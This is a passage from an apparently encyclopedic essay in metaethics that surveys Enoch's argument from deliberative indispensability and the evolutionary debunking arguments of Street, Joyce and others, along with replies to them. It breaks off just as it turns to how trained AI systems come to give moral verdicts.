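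David Enoch has the most developed proposal. In his dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism* (2003), he grants that we don't need normative truths to explain anything, but argues that we need them to deliberate, and that this is just as respectable a reason to believe in them. Normative truths are about what someone ought, or has reason, to do or believe. They include moral truths, if there are any, but also more ordinary ones, such as that a man with toothache has reason to see a dentist.

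### Enoch's argument from deliberation

Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, takes roughly the following argument from Enoch's 2011 book, *Taking Morality Seriously*:

1. If something is indispensable to a project that we cannot rationally give up, we are justified in believing that it exists.
2. Deliberating about what to do is a project that we cannot rationally give up.
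3. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deliberation.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

Suppose Priya has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her sick father. She could toss a coin, but someone who settled every serious question that way would be open to rational criticism. This is what Enoch means in premise 2. His 2007 paper, *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, relied instead on the idea that we cannot avoid deliberating. That was a weaker basis, because creatures designed to spend their lives on a worthless project could not avoid it either, and this would hardly justify the beliefs the project required.

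When Priya deliberates, she is trying to find out what she should do, and she worries about getting it wrong. She isn't picking at random, as a shopper might from identical tins of soup. As Schechter presents Enoch's reasoning, her deliberation makes sense only if she assumes that her question has an answer that doesn't depend on the deliberation itself. If choosing an option made it right, she would have nothing to work out.

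The answer could be independent of Priya's choice without being irreducibly normative. Perhaps she should do whatever would best satisfy her preferences in the long run, and what would satisfy them is a natural fact that she could easily get wrong. Enoch argues separately against such alternatives, but McPherson and Plunkett, in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, doubt that people who deliberate are committed to anything as specific as robust realism. They point out that the more Enoch builds into deliberation, the less plausible it is that nobody can rationally give it up.

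Enoch defends premise 1 by asking what entitles us to use inference to the best explanation. We trust a DNA test because we have evidence that such tests are reliable, but we seem entitled to rely on memory, perception and inference to the best explanation without first collecting evidence for them. In work with Schechter, Enoch proposed that we may rely on a method without such evidence if a project we cannot rationally give up has no chance of succeeding without it. Trying to understand the world is such a project. If good explanations don't tend to be true, inference to the best explanation will fail, but in that case we had no hope of understanding the world anyway.

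If we may infer a proton from a vapour trail because we can't rationally give up explanation, Harman's followers can't simply assume that explanation is the only project that matters. We can't rationally give up deliberation either, and Enoch challenges them to say why its requirements should count for less than those of explanation.

### From normative truths to moral ones

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that burning a cat is wrong. Deliberation requires only that there be some normative truths or other. A burglar deciding whether to break in through the door or the window is deliberating too, and he need only assume that one of them would be the better choice for him. Enoch says something similar about science, where explanation commits us to whatever our best explanations include, and we need further research to discover that they include electrons.

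Enoch therefore argues for moral truths separately. Someone who already believes in irreducibly normative truths can hardly object that irreducibly moral ones would be too strange or a wholly new kind of thing. But removing an objection to a belief doesn't provide a reason to hold it. The burglar could agree that there are truths about what he has reason to do, and insist that they all concern his own interests. We would still have to persuade him that he has reason not to rob people, and the fact that he deliberates doesn't help.

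His other main argument concerns morality directly. According to the course handout *Robust realism* (2026), it starts from a moral principle Enoch calls Impartiality, on which people whose mere preferences conflict should step back and accept an impartial solution. If one flatmate wants a blue kitchen and the other a green one, it would be wrong for either to insist, and they might toss a coin. If moral disagreements were also mere conflicts of preference, someone who opposes burning cats ought to toss a coin with someone who enjoys it. She ought not to, so moral disagreements must be about something more than preferences. This is a good argument against a crude subjectivist who shares our view about the coin. But it has moral premises, so it gives an extreme nihilist no reason to believe in moral facts.

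### Deliberating without assuming an answer

Schechter objects that people who deliberate don't have to assume that there is an answer, as long as they don't assume that there isn't one. Someone who has lost her keys can sensibly search the house without believing they are there, provided she hasn't concluded that they are somewhere else.

Enoch's definition of indispensability gives him a partial reply. He counts something as indispensable to a project if losing it would destroy or greatly reduce our reason to engage in the project. Sleep is not indispensable to science in this sense, because a scientist who never slept would do no research but would have as much reason as ever to want to. Someone who only thinks her keys might be in the house has less reason to search than someone who is sure they are there. But if she has no spare set and the house is small, she still has plenty of reason.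 Priya's choice matters a great deal to her and thinking about it takes little effort, so she too can reasonably deliberate while unsure whether there is an independent truth to find.

In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues that knowing a fact about what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do, and suggests that such knowledge may not be necessary for settling it either. Priya might conclude that she ought to stay and still have to decide whether to stay. If Clarke-Doane is right, normative truths are less closely connected with deliberation than Enoch needs them to be.

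### Whether usefulness is evidence of truth

McPherson and Plunkett mainly attack premise 1. They describe Hallie, who believes, against all the evidence, that when she sings in the shower she sounds exactly like Steve Perry of the band Journey. A demon then tells her that it will torture every sentient being if she stops believing this. She now has an overwhelming practical reason to keep the belief, but no more evidence about her voice than before.

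Enoch need not say that the demon's threat epistemically justifies Hallie's belief. If she lost the belief, she would fail to prevent the torture, but she would have as much reason as ever to want to prevent it. In this respect, her belief is like the scientist's sleep. McPherson and Plunkett use the example only to show how practical reasons for a belief differ from evidence for it, and they test Enoch's account with other cases.

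McPherson and Plunkett compare Sally with Sparky, an artificial intelligence that has the same sensory evidence and nearly the same memories. Sparky reasons about ethics exactly as Sally does and reaches the same conclusions, but cannot deliberate about what to do. On Enoch's account, Sally has a justification for believing in normative facts that Sparky lacks. McPherson and Plunkett find this very odd, since the only relevant difference is that Sally engages in a valuable activity. It would be equally odd if a demon could reduce someone's justification for believing in such facts by briefly switching off that person's ability to deliberate, without the person noticing.

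Their case of Marjorie is more damaging. She has strong evidence that whenever she decides what to do, scientists stop her decision from affecting her actions. There is little point in deliberating unless one's decisions might make a difference, so the belief that they might is indispensable to deliberation by Enoch's own definition. He must therefore say that Marjorie has some justification for this belief that doesn't depend on evidence, and that her evidence has to outweigh it. But whether a decision moves someone's arm seems a purely empirical matter. The same problem arises if deliberation requires us to believe in a strong kind of free will, because we might lack free will however much we need to believe in it.

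McPherson and Plunkett argue that whatever makes a method a basic source of justification must include some connection with truth. Reading tea leaves doesn't justify beliefs about the future because how the leaves look has nothing to do with what will happen. This is a much better explanation than the fact that we could manage our lives without tea leaves. They also consider the reply that deliberation is connected with truth because evolution has made us fairly reliable about what we ought to do. But in Enoch's theory, the belief is justified because deliberation is indispensable, and any reliability it may have plays no part in the justification.

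Enoch can still ask what justifies inference to the best explanation, if not its indispensability. McPherson and Plunkett don't offer a complete answer, but they can accept Enoch's account of that method. If we are trying to find true explanations, a method that is our only hope of success is also our only hope of reaching the truth. Deliberation, by contrast, aims at a decision, and it aims at a truth about what to do only if there is such a truth, which is what Enoch is trying to establish.

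Worsnip grants Enoch's account of basic methods for the sake of argument but still finds a gap in Enoch's argument. In explanation, both the things that our best explanations mention and the method of inferring that they exist are indispensable. Scientists use that method whenever they explain anything. The corresponding method for deliberation would be inferring that something exists because deliberation presupposes it. Priya doesn't use this method when she thinks about her father and the job. Philosophers use it when they argue for moral realism, but they could rationally stop doing so.

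Enoch suggested in correspondence with Worsnip that the indispensable method might be normative reasoning itself, though he acknowledged that this would be a major change to his argument. Worsnip thinks the revised argument might show that we are generally justified in our conclusions about what to do. But many opponents of realism already accept this, because they think such conclusions can be justified even if there are no irreducibly normative truths.

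### Criticism from the philosophy of mathematics

Enoch modelled his argument on the one for believing in numbers because science can't do without them. The philosophers of mathematics Alan Baker and Mary Leng criticised the comparison in a 2016 volume. Quine's version of the mathematical argument relies on holism, the view that evidence supports a scientific theory as a whole, including its mathematics. Holism wouldn't help Enoch, since truths about what Priya ought to do aren't part of any scientific theory. Enoch replies in *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics* (2016) that his argument doesn't need holism. This seems right, because premise 1 is about what a project requires, not how evidence supports theories.

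Enoch also considers several ways of taking the "easy road" with normative truths, as some nominalists do with numbers. For example, a juror can reason from the presumption that a defendant is innocent without believing it. Priya might likewise presume that her question has an answer. Enoch thinks his argument is in some respects more secure than the mathematical one. A presumption does seem a poor substitute for belief if she is agonising over the decision, but it may be all she needs to keep thinking.

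Leng also objects that Enoch uses an explicitly normative premise. The claim that we *cannot rationally* give up deliberating is a claim about what we ought to do, so an error theorist about all normative truths will reject it. Platonists have an advantage here because they argue from science that nominalists usually accept. But many of Enoch's opponents don't reject every normative claim, and anyone who says that we *ought not* to believe in facts that explain nothing is making one.

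### Better and worse explanations

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argued similarly in 1988 that anyone who uses inference to the best explanation already relies on evaluative facts, because the method requires us to judge some explanations better than others. Unless some explanations really are better, the method gives us no reason to believe in anything, including protons. But if some are, then there are evaluative facts, and any objection that would rule out all such facts must be mistaken.

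Harman could reply that "better" is only shorthand here. He thought that a good watch is one that does what watches are for, and perhaps a good explanation is one that is simple, explains a lot, and so on. But one hypothesis may be simpler while another explains more, and a list of virtues doesn't tell us which is better overall. LibreTexts' *Explanatory Virtue and Truth* quotes Harman's admission that there is a problem about the exact nature of these considerations, which he then leaves aside. Conflicts between interests likewise prevented him from reducing moral goodness to the satisfaction of interests.

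We can in principle decide how much weight to give simplicity by finding out how often simpler hypotheses are true, although this is hard to do. In ethics, by contrast, people disagree about the aim itself. A critic can therefore hold that "better explanation" means something like "better guide to the truth", which may be a natural fact, but that "morally better" has no comparable account.

Another reply is that explanations are better or worse only in the way that chess moves are. The rules of chess make some moves better than others, but nobody takes this as evidence for irreducible values. Swaine-Jameson (2022), in *Robust Metanormative Realism*, distinguishes this merely formal kind of normativity from the authoritative kind that robust realists believe in. Standards for explanation seem to have more authority than the rules of chess because, as McPherson and Plunkett note, indifference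 to those standards looks like a real fault in a person, while indifference to chess does not.

If some explanations are better in an authoritative sense that we can't reduce to anything natural, this would cause trouble for Harman's explanatory requirement. We can apparently explain why a physicist prefers one hypothesis by citing his training and the simplicity he sees in it, without adding that it really is better, just as we can explain the onlooker's judgment without adding that the act really is wrong. Someone who uses the requirement to reject wrongness would have to reject "better" too, and could then no longer say which explanations are best. Sayre-McCord's argument therefore works against critics who object to all irreducible values.

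Accepting evaluative facts about explanations doesn't take us much further towards moral facts. A nihilist can consistently say that the best explanation of our moral judgments leaves out moral facts, and mean by "best" exactly what other people mean. She accepts an evaluative fact about explanations but denies that any act is wrong. As with Enoch's argument, someone who accepts one kind of normative fact loses a general reason for rejecting other kinds, but still needs a reason to believe in them.

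McPherson and Plunkett consider combining the two arguments. On this proposal, facts about what we ought to believe are indispensable to working out what to believe, and moral facts would then be a small addition. They doubt that facts about what we ought to believe are indispensable in this way. When we wonder whether it will rain, we think about the clouds and not about what we ought to believe, and the question would still be worth settling if an oracle told us that there are no facts about what we ought to believe. Kelley makes a related argument in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, that creatures like us need to believe in robust normative facts to inquire successfully. Inquiry aims at truth, so this argument avoids much of the objection to Enoch's pragmatic account of justification. But a successful inquirer might need only norms of inquiry, and could investigate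 well without believing that cruelty is wrong.

### Rejecting the demand

Enoch accepts that moral facts need some credentials and offers alternatives to explanatory power. Tropman (2013), in *Making Sense of Explanatory Objections to Moral Realism*, questions the demand that moral facts explain things. She examines several motives for it and concludes that none reveals a special or compelling problem for realism. Tilley lists three things critics might mean when they say that a supposed moral fact must explain natural facts: that otherwise we can't know it, it isn't a genuine fact, or it isn't an objective one.

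The claim that genuine facts must explain something is hard to defend. The last flicker of light in the universe may explain nothing, but it will still have happened. Explanatory power is also a poor guide to objectivity. The fact that a banknote is worth ten pounds explains much of what people do with it, even though its value depends on what people think.

The claim about knowledge is closest to Harman's. As described earlier, Tropman objects that a critic who demands explanatory support already assumes that beliefs like Charles's belief that Alice acted justly are credible. She adds that Charles bases this belief on a general one, that keeping one's word at great cost is just. If he may hold the general belief without explanatory support, the critic's demand was unnecessary. If he inferred it because it explains other people's beliefs about justice, the same problem arises for their beliefs.

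Tilley replies that the same reasoning would protect beliefs about anything. By that reasoning, for example, it would be inappropriate to ask whether the existence of billions of galaxies explains an astronomer's belief in them unless we already found his belief credible. Tilley also notes that Tropman's argument works only against a critic who thinks that explaining a belief is *enough* to make a moral fact credible. Harman's requirement is only a necessary condition, so Tropman's argument does not count against it. But the requirement still needs a defence, and Tilley accepts that realists may be able to show that moral facts are credible for some other reason.

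Ronald Dworkin, Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon are more confident. They hold that moral properties cause nothing, and that this is not metaphysically or epistemically suspicious. Sarah McGrath calls such philosophers relaxed realists. Dworkin thought that only moral arguments can show a moral claim to be true or false, so the question whether cruelty is *really* wrong is itself a moral question. On this view, when Harman makes his comparison with protons, he applies the standards of physics to a subject that has its own standards.

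McGrath objects that realists shouldn't relax, and Roberts agrees. Both find little reassurance in the comparison with mathematics that relaxed realists often draw. Platonists can point to the use of mathematics in science, whereas relaxed realists have given up claiming anything similar for ethics. McGrath still hopes that realists can learn something about explanation from mathematics, and Roberts's argument for evaluative properties is an attempt to do so.

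A more basic difficulty is that other subjects have their own standards too. Believers in witchcraft agree on how to tell who is a witch. Relaxed realists can answer that witches are supposed to kill cows, so scientific evidence bears on whether they exist, whereas wrongness isn't supposed to cause anything. But suppose a community has rules for deciding which days are auspicious, and its members say that auspiciousness has no effects. Their claims could meet their own standards, and no scientific finding could contradict them, but we would still see no reason to believe that days have this property.

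Relaxed realists therefore need to say what makes morality different from the calendar of auspicious days. They could say that we are much more confident that cruelty is wrong, or count its wrongness as part of our evidence, but members of the community might say the same about their auspicious days. Enoch at least identifies a difference, since we could stop asking which days are auspicious and lose nothing, but we can't rationally stop asking what to do.

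## What follows if moral judgments are explained without moral facts

Evolution, culture and individual psychology may together explain every moral judgment anyone has made, including the onlooker's judgment that burning a cat is wrong. A debunking argument uses the origin of a set of beliefs as a reason to give them up or to reconsider their subject matter. Such arguments have several conclusions, which are easier to tell apart in a simpler case.

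Suppose a newspaper's weather columnist invents his forecasts on the train to work. The weather does nothing to explain what he writes. Readers who find out how he works have no reason to believe him. And if his editor insists that the forecasts have nearly always been right, she is describing an astonishing coincidence. The corresponding claims about morality are:

- Moral facts are *superfluous*, because we can explain moral judgments without them.
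- Moral judgments are *unjustified*, because their origin gives us reason to stop making them.
- If moral judgments are mostly true, this is an unexplained *coincidence*.

Harman's argument starts from the claim that moral facts are not needed to explain moral judgments, and it needs the explanatory requirement to draw any further conclusion. The weather has no influence on the columnist, but nobody doubts that there is weather, since it explains the wet streets. The charge of coincidence applies only to people who claim that moral judgments are mostly true. Realists usually claim this, but error theorists don't and so have no match between judgments and facts to explain.

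### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The best-known debunking argument comes from Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Her target is the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, which include desires and feelings of approval as well as considered judgments. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on the content of our evaluative judgments.
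2. Realists must say either that this influence is unrelated to the independent evaluative truths or that it is related to them.
3. If it is unrelated, most of our evaluative judgments are probably mistaken, which is hard to believe.
4. If it is related, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp the independent truths, which is a poor scientific hypothesis.
5. So we should reject realism.

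In support of premise 1, Street points out that a creature that treated danger as a reason to approach would soon die. Almost everywhere, people think that they should return favours and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them. On Street's account, selection shaped tendencies cruder than full judgments, tendencies to feel that something is called for, and these influenced what people came to judge. She doesn't claim that anyone inherits the judgment that favours should be returned. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt that they ought to kill other males' young, and our considered views about infanticide would presumably be different.

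*Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* notes that such arguments traditionally rest on a "how-possibly" story about the origin of our moral faculties, and Street admits that hers is speculative. But her argument doesn't depend entirely on that story. She says a similar dilemma would arise from any causal influence on our values, provided it was extensive enough and scientists could explain it better without independent evaluative truths. Realists would face the same choice if culture turned out to have mostly shaped our values.

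To illustrate premise 3, Street imagines setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. A realist may answer that we can steer, because people have reflected on their values for thousands of years and changed many of them. Street replies that we can assess some evaluative judgments only by relying on others. If selection distorted them all, the judgments we use to correct the others are distorted too.

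Realists are therefore more likely to say that selection led us towards the truth. Derek Parfit suggested that selection might have favoured our ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured the giraffe's long neck. Street calls this the tracking account. She compares it with the adaptive link account, on which evaluative judgments helped our ancestors by getting them to respond usefully to their circumstances. For example, parents who thought they should care for their children tended to do so and left more descendants, which explains the judgment without assuming that it is true.

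The adaptive link account is simpler, and it explains more clearly how the judgments helped. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but it isn't obvious how failing to notice an irreducibly normative truth would harm an animal. The adaptive link account also explains more. Many people are inclined to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. This may well have been useful to our ancestors, but a realist who thinks it wrong can't say that we have the inclination because we grasped a truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed. But a robust realist who holds that moral facts cause nothing would struggle to explain how selection responded to them.

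Naturalists seem better off, because if wrongness is identical with some natural property, such as causing needless suffering, our ancestors could have gained from detecting it. Street thinks the difficulty recurs when we ask which natural property wrongness is. A naturalist who is a realist in her sense must say that the answer doesn't depend on our attitudes. Selection could have made us good at noticing suffering without making us right that wrongness consists in causing it.

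Street concludes that evaluative truths depend on our attitudes. On the constructivist view she uses as an illustration, a person has a reason to do something if, in reflective equilibrium, she would judge that she has one. Natural selection led us to think it bad to break our bones, the judgment survives scrutiny in the light of our other values, and so it is true. People can still make mistakes, since someone's prejudice against outsiders may not survive the same scrutiny. The drawback is that someone whose attitudes consistently favoured cruelty might have no reason to spare the cat, and would not be mistaken in thinking so.

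Many realists will say that pain, at least, is bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. Street asks whether disliking a sensation is part of what makes it a pain. If it isn't, a drug could make a patient enjoy his pain, and it is hard to see why he would then have a reason to stop it. If it is, the badness of pain depends on an attitude. A realist can accept that the badness depends on this unreflective dislike but deny that it depends on anyone's *judgment* that pain is bad. This preserves much of the realist's claim, since the cat's pain would be bad even if nobody thought so.

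### Joyce's more sceptical argument

Richard Joyce, in his 2001 book *The Myth of Morality*, draws a bleaker conclusion. A Harvard lecture handout, *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), sets out his evolutionary story in two stages. Our ancestors first evolved to help their relatives. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when

*r* × *B* > *C*

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *C* is the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is ½, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Our ancestors then evolved to help non-relatives who could be expected to return the help. A mere desire to help is unreliable, because people get tired or want something else more. Joyce thinks selection therefore gave us a disposition to believe that we are *required* to help. He then argues:

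1. We evolved to make moral judgments because making them improved our ancestors' reproductive success.
2. Making them would have improved it even if they had not been true.
3. So we would have evolved to make moral judgments even if they had not been true.
4. So we evolved to make them irrespective of their truth.
5. So our moral judgments are unjustified.

Premise 2 is essential. We presumably also evolved to make arithmetical judgments because they were useful, but it was often useful to get them right. Someone who saw three lions enter a cave and two come out would be in danger if they concluded that the cave was empty.

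To support the last step, Joyce describes John, who is so paranoid that he would judge that Sally was out to get him whatever she did. Once we know this, his judgment gives us no reason to think that she is. The onlooker differs from John in that she would not have condemned the children for stroking the cat, so Joyce's argument has to be about the connection she makes between cruelty and wrongness. She might have made that connection whether or not the two were connected.

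Joyce also argues that our moral judgments are probably false. Learning that John is paranoid doesn't show that his judgment about Sally is probably false unless we also have independent reason to think that she means him no harm. Similarly, to conclude that moral judgments are probably false, we would need independent reason to think that there are no moral requirements. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* says that Joyce's reason is a version of Harman's argument, and objects that if Harman's argument is good enough for this purpose, it can establish nihilism without any appeal to evolution.

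Street finds widespread moral error so implausible that she rejects the realism that leads to it, while Joyce accepts the scepticism and keeps the idea that moral judgments claim to report independent requirements. His recent book *Morality: From Error to Fiction* makes the related argument that moral intuitions are untrustworthy and so can't justify moral beliefs. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, examines Joyce's reasons for distrusting these intuitions and finds them unpersuasive.

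### Why an irrelevant cause is not enough

Evolutionary debunking arguments share what *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* calls a causal premise, that natural selection explains a person's moral belief. To reach a conclusion about whether the belief is justified, a debunker needs a further principle. The obvious candidate is that we should give up beliefs caused by something unconnected with their truth.

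This principle is false. Schechter describes browsing the internet out of boredom and finding an article on the red-spotted newt. His boredom had nothing to do with newts, but it led him to several perfectly good beliefs about them. Growing up in the United States likewise gave him many beliefs about what English words mean, although where he lived has no bearing on whether those beliefs are true.

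In both cases the irrelevant cause led him to evidence, but this is not always enough to make such a cause harmless, nor is it always necessary. If someone discovers that boredom led him to read only one side of a dispute, the evidence he acquired is a reason for suspicion. A strong cup of coffee, on the other hand, might improve a detective's belief without supplying any new evidence, by helping her see what she should have concluded from the clues a week ago. And it is doubtful that evidence justifies beliefs such as the belief that bachelors are unmarried.

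On a more careful principle, the origin of a belief undermines it only if, setting aside our beliefs about the subject, we have good reason to think that this origin probably misled us. Schechter objects that this would threaten perception. Most of the perceptual systems a creature could have would give it false beliefs about its surroundings. We have good scientific reasons to think that ours does not, but we acquired those reasons by using our senses. If we have to set aside everything we learned that way, we should apparently distrust our senses.

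He suspects that there is no correct general principle about irrelevant influences, but others are still looking for one. *The epistemology of evolutionary debunking* (2021) acknowledges that the principles Street and Joyce used have met serious challenges, and proposes a new account of debunking meant to avoid them. But the columnist's readers can see what is wrong with his forecasts without a general principle, just by asking how the forecasts could have come to match the weather.

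### Explaining our reliability

Schechter thinks this question gives the strongest version of the argument against robust realism. If our moral beliefs are mostly true, as robust realists think, this is a striking fact, and there are three obvious ways to explain it. Our beliefs might determine the moral facts, but realists deny this about the basic moral facts. The moral facts might cause our beliefs, but robust realists deny this too. Or something else might explain both, in which case the realist has to say what it is. Leaving a striking fact within its scope unexplained counts against a theory. Schechter concludes that robust realists' beliefs are in tension with each other, but not that this proves them wrong.

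Evolution is not essential to this challenge, and the evolutionary story mainly draws attention to it. We trust eyesight even though it evolved, because we can explain how eyes came to be reliable. If we could explain our reliability about morality equally well, its evolutionary history wouldn't trouble us either. A broadly scientific view of the world already rules out any explanation of this reliability that evolutionary theory would rule out for a robust realist. A philosopher in 1800 who thought that wrongness caused nothing would have had the same problem without knowing about natural selection.

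The origin of our moral beliefs may matter more to naturalists, who can say that moral facts help to cause those beliefs. Findings in biology and psychology about that origin could make a particular version of this claim more or less credible.

Since the challenge is to give an explanation, not a proof, realists may rely on moral claims in answering it. Similarly, we explain why eyesight is reliable using facts about light and lenses that we learned partly by looking. Schechter adds that realists about logic and mathematics face challenges similar to the one facing robust moral realists, and few people want to give up realism about everything. Even defenders of a view like Street's need to explain why our judgments are reliable, because evaluative truths could depend on our attitudes in many ways, including some that would make most of our judgments false.

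### Third factors

Schechter regards the third possibility, that something else explains both the beliefs and the facts, as the most plausible direct answer for a robust realist. In Enoch's simplified version, the common factor is survival. Selection favoured ancestors who did what helped them survive, partly by encouraging them to think that such behaviour was good. Survival is usually good, so behaviour that promotes it is usually good too. Facts about survival therefore help both to cause our beliefs and to make them true. The match is no more mysterious than the match between a falling barometer and a storm, although in that case low pressure *causes* both.

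A similar reply threatens premise 2 of Joyce's argument. According to the handout, Robert Nozick objects that the features that make moral behaviour adaptive also make it morally required. If helping one another had not been required, it would have lacked those features, and believing it was required would not have been useful. This resembles Sturgeon's reasoning about the cat, and it also relies on our knowing which features make an act right.

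Enoch's explanation relies on the claim that survival is good. Schechter's challenge allows moral premises, so this answer to it doesn't beg the question, though critics naturally suspect that it does. But explanations of this sort are worryingly easy to construct. Suppose the community that believes in auspicious days came to think full-moon days auspicious because its ancestors held feasts on them. Its members could say that the full moon both causes their belief and makes the day auspicious, which would explain their reliability. They would have met the challenge just as Enoch does, without giving anyone else a reason to believe in auspicious days.

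Schechter himself worries that the proposal may not explain why what selection aims at should turn out to be good. The realist might say that this is a basic moral truth with no further explanation. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, avoids assuming that any such claim is true. He argues that realists can accept one horn of Street's dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other if it is false, so the dilemma adds nothing to their existing worries about moral knowledge. This may be right about the dilemma, but it doesn't resolve those worries, including how we could tell which case we are in.

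### Limits set by moral concepts

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau propose instead that our reliability comes partly from the nature of moral concepts. If a man sees nothing wrong with torture but calls stepping on the cracks in a pavement "wrong", he seems not to be talking about morality at all. On their view, anyone whose beliefs differ enough from the moral truth is thinking about something other than morality, so there is a limit to how mistaken a person can be about morality.

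Schechter gives three reasons to doubt that this is enough. First, people could still be wrong much of the time within the limit. Second, we would still need to know why we have *moral* concepts and not those of the man on the pavement. A realist can't say that the man's practice is as good as ours, and so has to explain why we were lucky enough to have the better one. Third, the question of what we ought to do, all things considered, seems to have no such limits built into it. Even if the man isn't talking about morality when he says "wrong", he can still understand the question of whether he ought to torture someone, and answer it badly.

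### Beliefs that could not easily have been false

Justin Clarke-Doane denies that realists have to explain our reliability. He argues that new information can undermine our beliefs about a subject only by giving us reason to doubt that they have one of two features, which Bhogal, in *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)*, defines along these lines:

- A belief is *sensitive* if, had it been false, the believer would not have held it, using the same method.
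- A belief is *safe* if the believer, using the same method, could not easily have had a false belief about that question or a similar one.

According to Clarke-Doane, if our basic moral beliefs are true, they are also safe, meaning that we could not easily have had false ones. For example, if it is wrong to kill people for fun, it is wrong in every possible situation, and anyone who now believes this would have to have been a very different person to deny it. Street's example of the lions shows that a species might have had very different values, but not that we could *easily* have had them.

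The belief is sensitive too, but only because of how philosophers usually understand "if it had been" claims. On the standard account, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when B is true in all the A-situations most like the actual one. If A is impossible, there are no A-situations in which B fails, so the claim is automatically true. Basic moral principles are supposed to be necessary, so it is true that if killing for fun had not been wrong, we would not have thought it wrong. But it is equally true that we *would* have thought it wrong. The belief therefore tracks the truth only in a formal sense, which does not explain how anyone came to hold it. Sturgeon's claim about the cat was more substantial, because the children could have been doing something innocent, and the onlooker would then have judged differently.

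Clarke-Doane has a reply to those who think this is a trick. Suppose we consider impossible situations, including one in which killing for fun is fine. We would probably still think it wrong there, so our belief that it is wrong is not sensitive. But by this standard we should also doubt that there are tables, because we would still believe in them even if atoms arranged in the shape of a table never made up a further object. He concludes that if sensitivity is this demanding, we shouldn't require it.

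However, a belief can be safe and sensitive and still deserve to be given up. Suppose a man is born with an unshakeable conviction that Goldbach's conjecture is true and has no opinion on any similar question. If the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, so his conviction is sensitive, and it is also safe because he could not easily have lacked it. But if he learns that the conviction comes from a quirk of his brain that has nothing to do with arithmetic, he should surely stop relying on it. For this sort of reason, Schechter objects that Clarke-Doane's principle makes beliefs in necessary truths much too easy to defend.

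Clarke-Doane could say that the discovery gives the man reason to doubt the conjecture, and therefore to doubt that his conviction is safe. That seems right, but a critic can then say the same about morality. As Schechter points out, if nothing explains why we are reliable, we have reason to think we may not be, and so that our moral beliefs may be neither safe nor sensitive.

### Bhogal's argument from theory choice

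Bhogal describes the resulting debate as a standoff. Explanationists say that a belief is in trouble if nothing connects it with the truth, however safe and sensitive it is, while modalists such as Clarke-Doane say that safety and sensitivity are all we should want. In his 2023 paper, Bhogal tries to break the deadlock by asking how scientists choose between theories, instead of asking whether particular moral beliefs are justified. He argues as follows against non-naturalist realism, which is close to what this discussion has called robust realism:

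1. If non-naturalist realism is true, the correlation between our moral beliefs and the moral truths is a big coincidence.
2. We have reason to reject theories that lead to big coincidences.
3. So we have reason to reject either non-naturalist realism or the correlation.

He uses "coincidence" to mean, roughly, a striking match that has no explanation. If a friend says she tossed a fair coin 50 times and got heads every time, we should doubt either that the coin was fair or that it landed as she says, because the odds against such a run are about a quadrillion to one.

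Modalists accept premise 1 on this reading but deny that the coincidence matters, because the match has the right modal features. Bhogal answers with an example from physics. A proton's positive charge is exactly the same size as an electron's negative charge. Bhogal considers a hypothetical theory, T, on which two separate basic laws set these charges and nothing connects the laws. According to T, the match could not easily have failed, since the laws of nature could not easily have been different, so the match has the counterpart of safety. If protons and electrons have their charges essentially, then any claim about what would have happened had one of the charges been different is automatically true, so the match also has the counterpart of sensitivity. Physicists would still have good reason to be dissatisfied with T. Bhogal concludes that the missing explanation is what matters.

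A modalist might say that T does explain the match, since one law explains the proton's charge and another explains the electron's. But even if we explained each of the friend's 50 tosses by how her thumb moved, it would still be remarkable that they all came up heads. A modalist might instead deny that the charges are essential to the particles. Bhogal replies that physicists should be dissatisfied with T whatever philosophers decide about essences. Modalists also can't easily say that physicists should accept T, because physicists are already looking for an explanation of a similar match, between quantities that very nearly cancel out in the mass of the Higgs boson, even though that match is plausibly a matter of law too.

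The example is a convincing objection to the claim that safety and sensitivity are enough, but the moral case differs from it in a way that is worse for the realist. Physicists can measure the two charges separately and discover that they match. Nobody can measure the moral truths separately from our moral beliefs, so realists assert a correlation that nobody has observed. Faced with T, physicists would still accept that the charges match and look for a better theory, while a critic of morality can more easily stop accepting that our moral beliefs match the moral truths.

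Bhogal says that committed non-naturalists are under pressure to give up the correlation between moral beliefs and moral facts, and so to believe that most of their moral beliefs are false. This is a little too strong, because someone who gives up the correlation need only accept that our moral beliefs do no better than chance. How many would then be true depends on how many possible answers each question has. Believing that we do no better than chance would still be uncomfortable. Bhogal leaves open whether someone could believe this and still be justified in believing that it is wrong to kill for fun.

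Premise 1 also assumes that third-factor explanations fail, which Bhogal argues in a companion paper. Realists who find Enoch's explanation adequate can therefore reject the premise. Modalists, who don't rely on such explanations, have two other options, which Bhogal mentions but thinks unpromising. They could try to show that explaining striking matches is less important in science than he claims, or they could look for a modal feature that the moral correlation has and the charges lack. The obvious difference is that laws of nature fix both charges, whereas moral truths are necessary and our beliefs about them are not. But this hardly helps the realist, because the match is even more surprising if our beliefs could have differed while the moral truths stayed the same.

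## What explains the moral judgments of trained AI systems

Debunking arguments about human moral judgments rely partly on speculation, because nobody kept records while evolution and culture shaped those judgments. Developers, however, do record how they train AI systems. A current language model will say that it is wrong to burn a cat for fun, and its developers can describe the process that led to this answer without mentioning any moral facts. This can make Harman's claim look plainly true of AI systems.

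### How a language model comes to give moral verdicts

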